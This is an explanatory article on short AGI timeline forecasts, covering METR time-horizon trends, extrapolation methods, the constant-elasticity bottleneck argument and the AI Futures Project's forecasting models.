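# Short AGI Timelines from Capability Trends, and the Bottleneck Objection

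## What the forecasts claim and what a bottleneck is

Artificial general intelligence (AGI) is an AI system that matches capable humans at nearly all cognitive work. Forecasts of its arrival have moved much closer in recent years. In *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis*, a review for the research organisation RAND, Sarma, Bhatt and colleagues (2026) report that the median forecast on Metaculus, a website that pools its users' predictions, moved from about 2070 in 2020 to about 2033 in early 2026. Metaculus settles its questions by concrete criteria that are easier to meet than many definitions of AGI, but surveys of researchers have also shifted toward earlier dates.

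A short timeline is a forecast that AGI, or the automation of AI research, will arrive within roughly ten years. Many short timelines rest on capability trends, which are measurements of AI performance over time. The forecaster extends a trend until it reaches a level that seems high enough for either milestone, and uses that year as the forecast. Critics reply with the bottleneck objection, which is that AGI and its effects also depend on chips, electricity, data, computing power for experiments, feedback from the real world, and people's willingness to adopt the technology. Any of these can limit the pace of progress if it grows slowly.

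### Three events under one name

People use "AGI" for at least three events. The first is that an AI capable of all cognitive work exists, probably inside the company that built it. The second is the automation of AI research, in which AI systems take over from the engineers and scientists who build AI. This is a narrower job, so it could happen earlier. The third is the automation of most work in the economy, which requires both a capable system and firms, hospitals and governments that put it to use. Sarma and colleagues observe that computer scientists typically forecast capability, while economists typically forecast economic change. A researcher who expects AGI by 2030 and an economist who expects no major effect on jobs until 2045 may therefore both be right.

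In the largest surveys, researchers estimate when the capable system will arrive, and their answers depend heavily on how the question is worded. Grace, Stewart and colleagues (2024) surveyed 2,778 researchers in autumn 2023 for *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI*. One question concerned "high-level machine intelligence", the point at which unaided machines can accomplish every task better and more cheaply than human workers. This is stricter than AGI as defined above because it includes physical tasks. The combined answers gave it a 10% chance by 2027 and a 50% chance by 2047. A second question concerned the "full automation of labour", the point at which machines could do every occupation better and more cheaply, and the combined answers gave that a 50% chance by 2116.

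An occupation is roughly a bundle of tasks, so a gap of 69 years is odd. Both questions included an instruction to consider feasibility and ignore adoption. Grace and colleagues do not know what explains the difference. Respondents may have pictured physical work when they read "occupations" but not when they read "tasks". The occupations question also came after questions about particular jobs, such as surgeon and truck driver, which may have made full automation seem further off. Respondents may also have forecast adoption despite the instruction. That mistake is easy to make. Sarma and colleagues describe the later date as requiring economic deployment, which contradicts the questionnaire's wording. *Definitional alignment before capability alignment*, a June 2026 paper on how to judge claims about AGI, adds that feasibility is hard to settle without deployment, since the clearest proof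 that a machine can do a job is that it already does the job.

The gap narrowed in the survey's next round, which the surveyors ran in December 2024 and published in September 2026. The 50% dates were 2042 for all tasks and 2098 for all occupations, according to Portfolio's *Nem csak a techcégek lázadói félnek* (2026), an article on a Hungarian news site. Only about 10% of invited researchers replied, and the surveyors think that staff of the leading AI companies were probably under-represented. The answers also predate nearly two years of rapid progress.

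Much earlier dates come from the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group that focuses on the automation of AI research and divides it into milestones. One milestone is the "automated coder", an AI that can replace an AGI project's entire coding staff. In August, Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead (2026) gave separate median dates for this milestone in *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update*: November 2027 for Kokotajlo, January 2029 for Halstead and January 2030 for Lifland. The spread around each median was wide. Lifland, for example, put a 10% chance on a date before June 2027 and another 10% on a date after October 2070.

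A later milestone is the "superhuman AI researcher", roughly the point at which a company would rather rely on automated researchers alone than on the best human researchers without AI. In *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) wrote in November that it would probably arrive in 2027. They also gave a 35–65% chance that AI able to automate all white-collar work would exist before 2028, assuming nobody deliberately slowed development by much. This second forecast is only about whether such AI exists, so it would still be correct if the AI existed in December 2027 and most office workers still had their jobs.

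Economists surveyed about the wider economy treat very capable AI and an automated economy as events that could be many years apart. Futurism's *Economists Starting to Admit They May Have Been Wrong About AI* reports a survey of 69 economists, along with AI specialists and experienced forecasters. One scenario assumed rapid progress by 2030, with AI that completes years of research in days and acts as independently as a chief executive. In that scenario, the economists expected 59.3% of working-age Americans to be in the labour force in 2030, down from about 61.9% at the time of the survey. They gave the scenario a probability of only 14%.

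So 2027, 2042 and 2098 answer different questions. But some of the disagreement remains even when forecasters use the same definition. Kokotajlo and Lifland work on the same model and forecast the arrival of the same automated coder, yet their medians in August were more than two years apart.

### How an extrapolation produces a date

To make a trend-based forecast, a forecaster chooses a measure, fits a growth curve to its past values, sets a threshold at which the event is supposed to occur, and reads off the date when the curve reaches it. The August update by Lifland and colleagues is an unusually simple example.

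Their measure is coding uplift, the factor by which AI assistance speeds up software engineers at the leading AI companies. Kokotajlo put it at 2. An uplift of 1 means no help, so the quantity that grows is uplift minus 1, which he estimated doubles every five months. He set the threshold for an automated coder at an uplift of 20. To reach it, uplift minus 1 has to rise from 1 to 19, which takes about 4.2 doublings, or 21 months. Counting from August 2026, that gives May 2028.

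Choosing a measure assumes that it rises and falls with the thing that matters. Even the current value of coding uplift is a matter of judgement. METR, a research organisation that tests the abilities of AI systems, found an uplift between 1.04 and 1.2, but it believes the study understated the effect because people who expected AI to help were less willing to take part. Staff at the AI company Anthropic gave an average of 4 in an internal survey. Starting from 1.2 instead of 2 would make the forecast date about a year later. Sarma and colleagues argue more generally that the link between any such score and general intelligence is unclear, and that developers who aim at a score can raise it without improving the ability behind it.

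Fitting a curve assumes that whatever drove past growth will keep driving it at the same rate. In *From AGI to ASI*, a study from Google DeepMind, Genewein, Franklin and colleagues (2026) extrapolate effective compute, which is training compute multiplied by the gain from better algorithms. Each dollar buys about 1.5 times as much computing power every year, spending on hardware has grown about 2.5 times a year, and algorithms have become about 3 times as efficient a year. The product is 11.25, which they round down to tenfold growth a year. Because the trend combines these three factors, it would slow if investors stopped raising their spending at that rate. Genewein and colleagues leave open whether tenfold yearly growth in effective compute would make capability grow exponentially or only by the same amount each year. They add that frictions in finite systems usually bend very fast growth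 into an S-shaped curve, and nobody knows where that would happen in the automation of AI research.

Setting a threshold assumes that some value of the measure is enough. The exact level matters less than one might expect, because under exponential growth, doubling the threshold delays the predicted date by only about one doubling time. Raising Kokotajlo's threshold from 20 to 32, the median figure in the group's full model, delays the predicted automated coder by less than four months. The forecast could fail, however, if no value of the measure is enough. The group's earlier forecasts relied on time horizons. An AI's time horizon is the length of task, measured by how long a skilled human takes, that it completes at a stated success rate. Lifland and colleagues concede that it is unclear which time horizon corresponds to an automated coder, or whether any finite one does.

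Thresholds also move with the forecaster's impressions. *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (Kokotajlo, Lifland and Halstead, 2026) reports that Kokotajlo cut the time horizon he required from three years to one because a new model, Claude Opus 4.6, had impressed him. He also shortened his estimate of the doubling time from 5.5 months to 4. Together with new data, these changes brought his median for the automated coder forward from late 2029 to mid-2028. Revising a threshold in light of evidence is legitimate, but it means that part of the movement in a trend-based forecast comes from judgement about where to set the threshold.

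Reading a date off the chart assumes that nothing outside it delays the event once the curve has crossed the threshold. Forecasters state some of the conditions this requires. The August dates, for instance, hold only if companies go as fast as is technically feasible. They leave others unstated, most importantly that there will be enough of every other input when AI labour becomes plentiful.

### What a bottleneck is

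Economists call inputs complementary when they work only in combination, so adding more of one yields little if the others stay fixed. A haulage firm with one lorry gains little from a tenth driver. The lorry is the bottleneck, the scarce input that limits output when the other inputs are plentiful. In AI research, researchers (human or AI) are like the drivers, and experiment compute, the computing power used to test ideas, is like the lorry.

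How tightly a bottleneck binds depends on how well one input can stand in for the other. The standard way to express this is the constant-elasticity formula:

Y = (aL^r + (1−a)K^r)^(1/r)

Y is output, L is the quantity of one input (say, research labour) and K is the quantity of the other (say, experiment compute). The weight of L in production is a, which lies between 0 and 1. The elasticity of substitution measures how easily one input replaces the other, and r determines it through the formula 1/(1−r). At an elasticity of zero, the inputs combine in fixed proportions, like drivers and lorries. At higher values, a producer short of one input can compensate with more of the other.

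Take a = 0.5 and start with one unit of each input, so that output is also 1. Now raise L tenfold and leave K alone. An elasticity of 0.5 means r = −1, and output becomes 1/(0.5/10 + 0.5), or about 1.8. At an elasticity of 1, r is zero and the formula as written breaks down, but as r approaches zero it approaches L^a × K^(1−a). That is the square root of 10 here, about 3.2. An elasticity of 2 means r = 0.5, and output is (0.5 × √10 + 0.5)², about 4.3. The same calculation for other increases in L gives this table:

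| Labour multiplied by | Output at elasticity 0.5 | Output at elasticity 1 | Output at elasticity 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 1.33 | 1.41 | 1.46 |
| 10 | 1.8 | 3.2 | 4.3 |
| 100 | 1.98 | 10 | 30 |
| Any amount | Always below 2 | No ceiling | No ceiling |

The three cases are almost indistinguishable when labour only doubles. They differ noticeably only when the inputs are far out of proportion, as they would be if AI supplied research labour in bulk. The elasticity is therefore hard to estimate for AI research, because we can learn little about it from years in which labour and compute grew together.

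An elasticity below 1 always implies a ceiling, though the ceiling may be high. With the same weights, the ceiling is 2 at an elasticity of 0.5 and 16 at 0.8. Showing that two inputs are complementary therefore establishes that a limit exists, but not that it is low enough to matter. The ceiling also rises in proportion to K, so doubling compute doubles the most that unlimited labour can produce with it. In the long run, a bottleneck of this kind limits output growth to the growth rate of the scarce input, which may be fast.

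When the elasticity is 0.5, the constant-elasticity formula has the same form as Amdahl's law, which Gene Amdahl formulated for computers that split a task among many processors. If a share p of a job runs s times faster and the rest runs at its old speed, the whole job runs 1/((1−p) + p/s) times faster. This is the constant-elasticity formula with r = −1, a = p, L = s and K = 1. If 10% of a job can't be sped up, making the other 90% ten times faster makes the whole job 5.3 times faster, and making it a hundred times faster makes the whole job 9.2 times faster. Even if the 90% took no time, the whole job would run only ten times faster.

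The law treats the slow 10% as fixed, but people may be able to rearrange the job so that the slow part shrinks. Genewein and colleagues describe how tasks that still require humans could become bottlenecks across the economy as AI takes over the rest, and how these bottlenecks would increase the pressure to automate those tasks.

The scarce input depends on the event being forecast. A shortage of compute for experiments may limit the automation of AI research but have little effect on how fast hospitals or building firms adopt AI, so the bottleneck objection can be strong against one forecast and weak against another. Forecasters who extend the trends expect the inputs behind past progress to keep growing, and expect abundant AI labour to find substitutes for any that run short. Their critics expect some of those inputs to stay scarce and hard to replace, so that the date of the event depends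 on how fast the slowest of them can grow.

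## The case for extending the trends

The case for short timelines rests mainly on the fact that AI systems have improved fairly steadily for years, through several changes of technique. Forecasters who extend these trends see no strong reason for them to change soon. Early forecasters had to extend trends in computing power, because AI systems could do too little for anyone to plot their performance. Newer forecasts extend measurements of what the systems can do.

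### Forecasts from computing power

Hans Moravec, a roboticist, estimated how many operations the human brain performs each second and asked when computers would match it. In 1988 he predicted AGI in 2010, and in 1999 he moved the date to 2040. Ray Kurzweil, an inventor, and Shane Legg, later a co-founder of DeepMind, used the same method in about 2000, and both predicted the late 2020s. *AI Futures Timelines and Takeoff Model* (2025), a post from the AI Futures Project, recounts these forecasts and judges that they compare well with what most people at the time would probably have predicted.

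A computer could match the brain's speed long before anyone could afford to train a brain-like program on it, because modern AI systems get their abilities from training, which takes far more computation than answering a question. Ajeya Cotra's 2020 report on "biological anchors" estimated the computation that training would require, using biological quantities that suggest how large the number might be. A low anchor is the computation one brain performs between birth and adulthood, and a far higher one is the computation nervous systems performed over all of evolution. Cotra weighted the anchors to get a range of requirements, then projected when growth in effective compute from cheaper chips, bigger budgets and better algorithms would let a developer meet them. Her median date was 2050.

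The anchors differ by many orders of magnitude, but this matters less the faster effective compute grows. If effective compute doubles every year, a 1,000-fold error in the compute requirement moves the predicted date by ten years. If it grows tenfold every year, as Genewein and colleagues estimate, the same error moves the date by three years. A later model by Tom Davidson, which took its training requirement from Cotra's method and added AI's own contribution to research, originally predicted AGI in 2040. Compute and algorithms then improved faster than the model assumed. With the observed growth rates, the model gives a median in the late 2020s or early 2030s, according to *AI Futures Timelines and Takeoff Model*.

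*Situational Awareness*, a 2024 essay by former OpenAI researcher Leopold Aschenbrenner, compares new AI models with earlier ones rather than with the brain. It measures progress in orders of magnitude, or factors of ten, of effective compute. Training compute was growing by about half an order of magnitude (a factor of 3.2) a year. Algorithms were improving at about the same rate, so effective compute was growing roughly tenfold a year. Aschenbrenner added a less certain gain from "unhobbling", his word for changes that release abilities a trained model already has. Examples include letting a model reason at length before it answers and giving it tools and software for working through long tasks. He put this gain at very roughly another half an order of magnitude a year.

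At these rates, effective compute would grow 10,000-fold between GPT-4's release in March 2023 and 2027, or a million-fold if unhobbling counts in full. Aschenbrenner compared this with the previous four years, when, he wrote, the step from GPT-2 to GPT-4 took AI from a preschooler's level to a bright high-school student's. He argued that another step of that size would produce a system able to do the work of an AI researcher or engineer by 2027, and that this conclusion requires only "believing in straight lines on a graph".

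Aschenbrenner's forecast also depends on the school-age comparison. Orders of magnitude measure what developers put into a model, and he used his impression of two earlier models to estimate how much ability each order of magnitude adds. GPT-4 could write a better essay than most teenagers but still fail at chores any teenager could manage, so the comparison is little help in predicting the year a model will be able to do a researcher's work. The AI Futures Project gives a similar reason for no longer using the brain as a yardstick. It now considers test results better evidence of how much effective compute AGI needs, and it extends the trend in METR's results.

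### How METR measures a time horizon

METR measures an AI system's ability in human working time. *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* (Kwa, West et al., 2025) introduced the method with 170 tasks from software engineering, machine learning, cybersecurity and general reasoning. The easiest, such as picking out which of four files is a shell script, take a person a few seconds. One nine-minute task is to find and fix a bug in the input files of a molecular simulation. An eight-hour task is to make a program for testing financial trades run thirty times faster. The longest tasks take about 30 hours. Every task comes with written instructions and automatic scoring.

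METR paid professionals with an average of about five years' experience to attempt the tasks, and timed more than 800 attempts totalling 2,529 hours. A task's length is the geometric mean of the successful times, except for 21 tasks whose lengths the researchers estimated themselves.

Each AI model then attempted each task about eight times. Models succeed less often as tasks get longer, and METR describes the decline with a logistic curve:

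p = 1 / (1 + e^(−β(log h − log t)))

Here p is the chance of success, t is the length of the task, and h and β are numbers fitted separately for each model. When t equals h, the exponent is zero and p is one half, so h is the 50% time horizon. The parameter β determines how steeply the chance of success falls as tasks get longer. The same curve gives the horizon for any other success rate. The 80% horizon is h × (1/4)^(1/β), which is always shorter than h but closer to it when the curve is steeper.

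The last step is to plot the logarithm of each model's horizon against its release date and fit a straight line. A straight line on this plot means exponential growth, and its slope gives the doubling time. In the original study, the horizon rose from 2 seconds for GPT-2 in 2019 to about 110 minutes for OpenAI's o3 in 2025, doubling every 207 days (95% confidence interval 166 to 240 days).

People often misread a time horizon as the length of time an AI can work on its own, an error that one of the method's main authors corrects in a January note on its limitations from METR (2026). AI systems usually finish the tasks they can do several times faster than people. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*, the page where it posts new results, adds that a thousand separate one-hour problems don't make a thousand-hour task, because a team could split them up. A long task in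 METR's sense is more like debugging a complicated system, where each repair exposes a new fault.

The 50% success rate at a model's time horizon is an average over tasks of that length, and the rate on individual tasks can be much higher or lower. GPT-5's measured horizon was a little over two hours on METR's original task suite. On tasks of 90 minutes to three hours, GPT-5 always succeeded at about a third, always failed at another third, and had mixed results on the rest.

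The human in the comparison is a newcomer to the project. When Kwa and colleagues timed people on real problems in METR's code, outside contractors took 5 to 18 times as long as the staff who maintained it. At those ratios, a maintainer would need only about half an hour to an hour and a half to do what takes a contractor eight hours. A model with an eight-hour horizon may therefore save an experienced employee much less than a day.

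### The series and its slope

In January 2026, METR (2026) released a revised suite called Time Horizon 1.1. It has 228 tasks, 31 of which take eight hours or more, up from 14. The first four rows below come from that release. The last three come from Metavert's *METR Benchmarking*, a web page that reproduces METR's data file as it stood in October 2026, after a correction to the statistics.

| Model | Release | 50% horizon | 95% interval |
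|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | March 2023 | 3.5 minutes | 1.6–6.9 minutes |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | February 2025 | 60 minutes | 32–106 minutes |
| o3 | April 2025 | 2.0 hours | 1.2–3.4 hours |
| GPT-5 | August 2025 | 3.6 hours | 2.0–8.0 hours |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | November 2025 | 4.9 hours | 2.7–10.4 hours |
| GPT-5.2 | December 2025 | 5.9 hours | 3.3–13.6 hours |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | February 2026 | 12.0 hours | 5.3–60.6 hours |

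The doubling time depends on where the trend line starts. METR found a doubling time of 196 days with the oldest models included, 131 days when starting in 2023, and 89 days when starting in 2024. Over a year, a horizon that doubles every 196 days grows about 3.6-fold, while one that doubles every 89 days grows about 17-fold.

Some of the apparent acceleration comes from the choice of tasks. On the old suite, the doubling time since 2024 was 109 days. The new suite lowered the horizons of two versions of GPT-4 by 35% and 57% and raised GPT-5's by 55%, which made the trend line steeper even though the models were mostly the same. The 2024 fit also rests on few models. Kwa and colleagues had only seven from 2024 and early 2025 and put little confidence in that slope, though they found that o3 was further above the long-run trend than chance would readily explain.

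*METR time horizons now 10x year*, a post responding to the January figures, attributes the recent speed partly to reinforcement learning, in which a model practises tasks and is rewarded for success. Developers have been raising their spending on this kind of training very quickly from a low base. Once it takes up a sizable share of their computing budgets, it can't keep growing faster than the budgets do, so the post predicts a slower pace from 2026 or 2027. Even with that slowdown, its median forecast for AGI is three years away.

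In March, METR (2026) removed a penalty on steepness that had made all its fitted curves slightly too flat. The penalty had raised the 50% horizons of the strongest models and lowered those of the weakest. Removing it cut recent models' horizons by up to 20% and changed earlier ones less. The published doubling times of 89 and 131 days predate the correction, so both are slightly too short. Correcting them would lengthen each by only about 4%, because a 20% cut is about a third of a doubling and each fit covers about eight doublings.

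### From twelve hours to a month and a year

Kwa and colleagues extended their line to 167 hours, a month of full-time work. They chose this target for two reasons. An AI that could do a task better than most knowledgeable people who had a month to do it could write large software applications, found companies and make scientific discoveries. A month is also about how long a new employee needs to become useful, so an AI with that horizon might be able to learn a job the way a new employee does.

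From Claude Opus 4.6's 12 hours to 167 hours is a factor of 13.9, or 3.8 doublings. A working year of 2,000 hours is 7.4 doublings away. Counting from the model's release in early February 2026 gives these dates:

| Doubling time | 167-hour horizon | 2,000-hour horizon |
|---|---|---|
| 89 days (models since 2024) | January 2027 | November 2027 |
| 131 days (models since 2023) | June 2027 | September 2028 |
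| 207 days (original study, models since 2019) | April 2028 | April 2030 |

Allowing for the March correction moves the dates in the upper two rows back by about two to six weeks.

The original study put the central date for a 167-hour horizon in mid-2029. The same 207-day doubling time now gives April 2028, because the calculation starts from the best model, which lies well above the old line. If that model's 12-hour measurement was too high by chance, every date in the table is too early. *The Customer Is the Builder* (2026), a paper on the economics of software, avoids relying on one model by extending the fitted line to the same thresholds. It refits the line 10,000 times to different samples of models to see how much the dates vary. The resulting spread reflects the choice of models but leaves out uncertainty about METR's tasks, so the true spread is wider.

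Opus 4.6's interval is wide, from 5.3 to 60.6 hours. At a doubling time of 131 days, the low end puts the 167-hour horizon in November 2027 and the high end in August 2026. This 15-month range is about the same as the difference between the top and bottom rows of the table. Kwa and colleagues note that even if all their measurements were wrong by a factor of ten, the trend would still predict that in under a decade AI will complete many software tasks lasting days or weeks.

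These dates are for reaching time horizons on software and research engineering tasks, not for AGI. Kwa and colleagues say their forecast is about a one-month horizon on software tasks. The 2,000-hour column is more relevant to the automated coder, since Kokotajlo's threshold for that milestone was a horizon of about a year. Extending the trend in a straight line also assumes that growth won't speed up as AI takes over research or slow down as compute runs short. The AI Futures Project's model allows for both possibilities.

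### How firm the readings are

Success half the time is a low standard for work that nobody checks. In the original study, models' 80% horizons were four to six times shorter than their 50% horizons. Opus 4.6's is ten times shorter, at about 70 minutes. Opus 4.5's 80% horizon was 49 minutes, so the 80% horizon rose by less than half between the two models, while the 50% horizon more than doubled. Reaching a 167-hour horizon at 80% success from 70 minutes takes 7.2 doublings, and the dates become November 2027, August 2028 and February 2030.

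The shape of the fitted curve accounts for part of this gap. A logistic curve predicts almost certain success on very short tasks, but real models occasionally fail them. Fitting those failures flattens the whole curve, which lowers the 80% horizon and raises the 50% horizon. METR showed the effect by changing Opus 4.6's record so that it succeeded at every task under 15 minutes. Although this change only improved the model's record, its 50% horizon fell from 12 hours to 9, while its 80% horizon nearly doubled to more than two hours. Most of the reasonable alternatives that METR tried also lowered the 50% horizons of recent models, but METR concluded that the estimates generally stayed within the published intervals.

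The choice of tasks matters more than the choice of curve. METR had human times for only 5 of the 31 tasks rated at eight hours or more, and estimated the rest. On tasks with both an estimate and an actual time, about 80% of METR's estimates were within a factor of four of the actual time. With estimates this noisy, the tasks that appear longest are more likely than the others to have been overestimated, which inflates the horizons of the strongest models. METR's rough correction would lower those horizons by about 30%, though METR couldn't rule out any reduction from zero to 60%. A 30% reduction is about half a doubling, so it would delay the dates above by six to fifteen weeks.

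A developer could also raise its score by training on similar material. *How to game the METR plot* points out that the 2025 results depended heavily on 14 tasks of one to four hours whose topics were public, so a company might train for them unintentionally. METR tested for this by leaving out the tasks it had published. Most models' 50% horizons moved by 5–10%, but that of the leading model, Opus 4.6, fell by 40%, from 11 hours 59 minutes to 7 hours 11 minutes. Nearly all of the drop came from a handful of machine-learning problems, including one that Opus 4.6 solved every time and Opus 4.5 had never solved. Anthropic told METR that it had not trained on the public tasks, and METR thinks the model may be very good at problems of this kind.

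All this makes short stretches of the graph hard to read. *You're gonna need a bigger boat (benchmark), METR* observes that the intervals for GPT-4 and Claude 3.5 Sonnet overlap substantially, although the second model came out 15 months later and was obviously more capable. The post accepts that the trend is visible over several years. The slope is more certain than any single point, because a suite that happens to contain easy tasks raises every model's horizon together, and Kwa and colleagues were more confident in the slope for this reason. That is reassuring about the long-run trend, but it doesn't help much in choosing between 89 and 131 days, since changing the tasks moved the recent slope by 20 days.

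A more serious difficulty is that the tests have become too easy for the best models. METR's *February 2026 progress report* (2026) called even the enlarged suite nearly saturated, meaning that the best models could do almost all of its tasks. When METR added an early version of Claude Mythos Preview to its graph in May, it warned that measurements above 16 hours are unreliable. The three slopes in the table imply horizons of about 113, 55 and 31 hours by 20 November 2026. All are longer than any task in the suite, so the suite could not show which slope was right.

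The extrapolation to 167 hours therefore covers lengths at which Time Horizon 1.1 has no tasks, and the relationship between length and difficulty may be different there. Nguyen and Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, tested this relationship within the existing range. METR's method assumes that each doubling of a task's length makes it harder for AI by the same amount. Nguyen and Fithian estimated each task's difficulty from the results of 26 AI systems and found that this roughly holds, except between 2 and 30 minutes, where longer tasks are hardly more difficult than shorter ones. Going from a 3-minute horizon to a 30-minute one is therefore much easier than going from 30 minutes to 5 hours, although both are tenfold increases and look the same on METR's graph. They see no reason why difficulty should follow a straight line beyond 30 hours. It could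 flatten again, which would bring the month-long horizon forward, or become steeper, which would delay it. They do not dispute that horizons have grown exponentially so far.

In November, METR addressed the shortage of long tasks with an updated set of evaluations, which Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) reported on in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*. According to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), some of the new tasks are far longer than the old ones, and some are more open-ended. Some capabilities were still growing exponentially, but the models did worse on tasks that called for judgement. When METR asked them to design new AI evaluations, its staff considered none of the designs useful. The trend had continued into late 2026 for work that a program can check, which is the kind of work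 METR's trend line had always described.

### The Epoch Capabilities Index

Any single benchmark eventually becomes too easy, so the Epoch Capabilities Index, from the research organisation Epoch AI, combines many benchmarks into one score. It uses item-response theory, a method from educational testing for comparing students who sat different exams. The method gives each AI model a number for ability and each benchmark a number for difficulty, and assumes that the chance of success depends on the difference between them. It then finds the numbers that, together, best explain all the results. A model that does well on hard benchmarks gets a high ability, and a benchmark counts as hard if able models do badly on it. When the best models have mastered an old benchmark, newer benchmarks can extend the scale, provided that some models have taken both.

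The drawback is that the scale has no natural unit, which Nguyen and Fithian describe as the main difference from METR's approach. A horizon of 167 hours means something outside the test, whereas a score on the index only shows how a model compares with other models. A forecaster can use the index to see whether progress is speeding up, but needs another way to decide which score would count as AGI.

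The most striking recent evidence of acceleration comes from the index. METR spent 11 weeks inside Anthropic studying how much AI was speeding up the company's research, and published its findings on 5 November 2026. Anthropic keeps its own version of the index, and the Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?* reports that scores on it had risen 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before (95% interval 1.5 to 2.8).

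The figure depends on models that the public hasn't seen. In *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, the blogger thezvi argues that these models rule out a single jump, at Claude Mythos, with no change in the underlying rate, a reading that someone looking only at released models could still defend. According to Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026), METR put the overall speed-up in Anthropic's progress on well-defined tasks at 1.3 to 3 times. It warned that the index covers work that is easy to check and may overstate real improvement, and that progress between 2023 and 2025 may have been unusually slow, which would make later progress look faster by comparison. Before publication, Anthropic also removed most of the evidence that METR considered most useful, so outsiders can't repeat the analysis.

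The two trends are more compatible than their different units suggest. Nguyen and Fithian also computed an ability score from METR's data without converting it into human time. After rescaling, the scores nearly matched the logarithms of METR's published time horizons. So on these tasks, a steady gain in ability seems to correspond to a time horizon that doubles at a steady rate. If the same holds for Anthropic's index, a rise at 1.9 times the old rate would roughly halve the doubling time.

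### Why forecasters trust the line

The most common reason for extending the trend is how long it has lasted. Time horizons grew from 2 seconds for GPT-2 to 12 hours for Opus 4.6, a factor of more than 20,000, or about 14 doublings in seven years. Reaching a month-long horizon would take fewer than four more. The growth continued as developers moved from simple text prediction to models that reason at length and use tools. METR compared exponential growth with straight-line and hyperbolic growth on the data up to March 2025, and exponential growth fitted much better. METR didn't fit an S-shaped curve, because the early half of such a curve looks exponential and the data contain no slowdown from which to estimate where it would bend. For the same reason, the data can't rule out a bend just ahead.

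Kwa and colleagues also found exponential growth when they applied their method to SWE-bench Verified, a set of real programming problems with its own estimates of human time. The doubling time was about 70 days, which is probably too short because those estimates were too low for the easiest problems. METR later found similar exponential trends in other fields, though the absolute time horizons were very different. *Is there a half-life for the success rates of AI agents?* (2025) treats the clarity of METR's trend as a sign that the time horizon measures something real, since it puts very different tasks on one scale.

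An unrelated measure tests models on questions they must answer without first writing out any reasoning. Its creators used data up to April 2026 to forecast that the 50% horizon could exceed 7 minutes by 2028 and would be about 30 minutes by the end of the decade. *Estimating GPT-6 Astra's no-CoT Time Horizon* puts OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra at probably 15 to 40 minutes already, though the estimate is imprecise because the model answers so many of the questions correctly.

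Revenue is another trend that can be extended. *AI Futures Timelines and Takeoff Model* puts the leading AI companies' revenue at about $20 billion a year in late 2025, growing 4.1-fold annually. At that rate, it would reach $100 trillion, most of the world's economic output, around the end of 2031. The post calls this extrapolation somewhat silly, since every earlier fast-growing industry levelled off, but gives it some weight because AI could in principle do any job.

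This agreement is weaker evidence than the number of measures suggests. Sarma and colleagues consider the shift toward earlier dates a stronger signal because it appears across several forecasting methods, but add that all the methods share significant limitations. The performance tests in particular measure the same few companies' models, mostly on tasks that a program can score, which are the tasks where reinforcement learning works best. If progress were much slower on work that is hard to score, most of these measures would not show it.

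The extrapolators' remaining argument is that AI has often passed limits that people had announced. In *AI Futures Timelines and Takeoff Model*, Kokotajlo describes the past decade as one in which AI overcame one supposed limitation after another. In a small example from METR, Kwa and colleagues read 31 failed attempts by a late-2023 version of GPT-4 and found that in 12 of them the model had kept repeating an action that didn't work. That looked like a basic inability to learn from mistakes. Only 2 of 32 failures by o1, a model released about a year later, were of this kind. The number of tasks abandoned too early rose from 8 to 16, though o1 was failing at harder tasks.

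Past objections have failed, which makes the next one less likely to be right but doesn't prove that no limit exists. Kokotajlo takes two objections seriously: current models learn little from experience once their training ends, and they need far more data than a person does to learn the same thing. He thinks solutions to both could be a few years away, but says he doesn't know. The post claims only that it is reasonable to extend METR's line for at least the next few years. That is long enough for the horizon to reach a working month at any of the three slopes.

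## AI 2027 and the models that add automated research

The AI Futures Project has built two models that include factors a straight-line extension of METR's trend leaves out, mainly AI's help with research and the limits on compute and staff. The second model included more of the bottlenecks and gave dates three to five years later than the first, though revisions in 2026 have moved those dates earlier.

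The first model accompanied *AI 2027*, a scenario the group published in April 2025. In the story, a leading AI company nearly automates its coding in early 2027. Its AI systems then improve their successors so quickly that within about a year the company has AI far better than the best humans at every cognitive task. Lifland explains in AXRP's *Eli Lifland on AI 2027*, a podcast interview from August 2026, that 2027 was Kokotajlo's median when the group began writing. His median had moved later by publication, but the team still considered 2027 one of the most likely single years. The most likely year can come well before the median because the remaining probability is spread over decades.

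### Two routes to a superhuman coder

Lifland and Jurkovic (2025), in *Timelines Forecast*, tried to predict when the "superhuman coder", a more demanding milestone than the automated coder, would arrive. With 5% of its compute, a company could run thirty times as many of these AI agents as it has research engineers. Each agent would finish coding tasks thirty times faster than the company's best engineer. The agents would write and run experiments, but the definition doesn't require them to decide which experiments are worth running.

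One of their two methods extends METR's time horizons. It starts from Claude 3.7 Sonnet's 80% horizon of 15 minutes and uses a doubling time of 4.5 months, a compromise between METR's long-run figure of seven months and its figure of 3.5 months since 2024. The forecasters chose different horizons at which an AI would count as a superhuman coder: Jurkovic chose a month and a half, and Lifland chose ten years, with an 80% interval from one month to 1,200 years. Lifland thought six months would be enough if the horizon were measured on a company's real work and timed against its best staff, but he set a much higher figure on METR's scale to allow for the limitations of METR's tasks and human timings.

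The method adds four months for making the AI fast and cheap enough, and subtracts about one month because companies have better models in-house than they have released. It also assumes that AI increasingly speeds up the research. The forecasters then run the calculation many times, drawing each uncertain number from a range. Both forecasters' medians were in 2027, even though Lifland's threshold was eighty times higher than Jurkovic's.

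The other method, "benchmarks and gaps", starts from RE-Bench, a set of AI research engineering problems from METR. People who worked on them for eight hours had a median score of 0.66, and Claude 3.7 Sonnet had reached about 0.6 when it could submit the best of several attempts. Lifland and Jurkovic fitted an S-shaped curve to past records, and it reached 1.5, roughly the level of the best human experts, in 2026. They then listed what an AI with that score would still be unable to do, and estimated how many months each gap would take to close at the 2024 rate of progress. FutureSearch, a forecasting company, gave its own estimates:

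| Gap | Lifland | Jurkovic | FutureSearch |
|---|---|---|---|
| Completing month-long tasks | 18 | 16 | 12.7 |
| Handling very large codebases | 3 | 3 | 11 |
| Working without ready-made tests | 6 | 3 | 18.3 |
| Running several connected projects | 1.4 | 1.2 | 2 |
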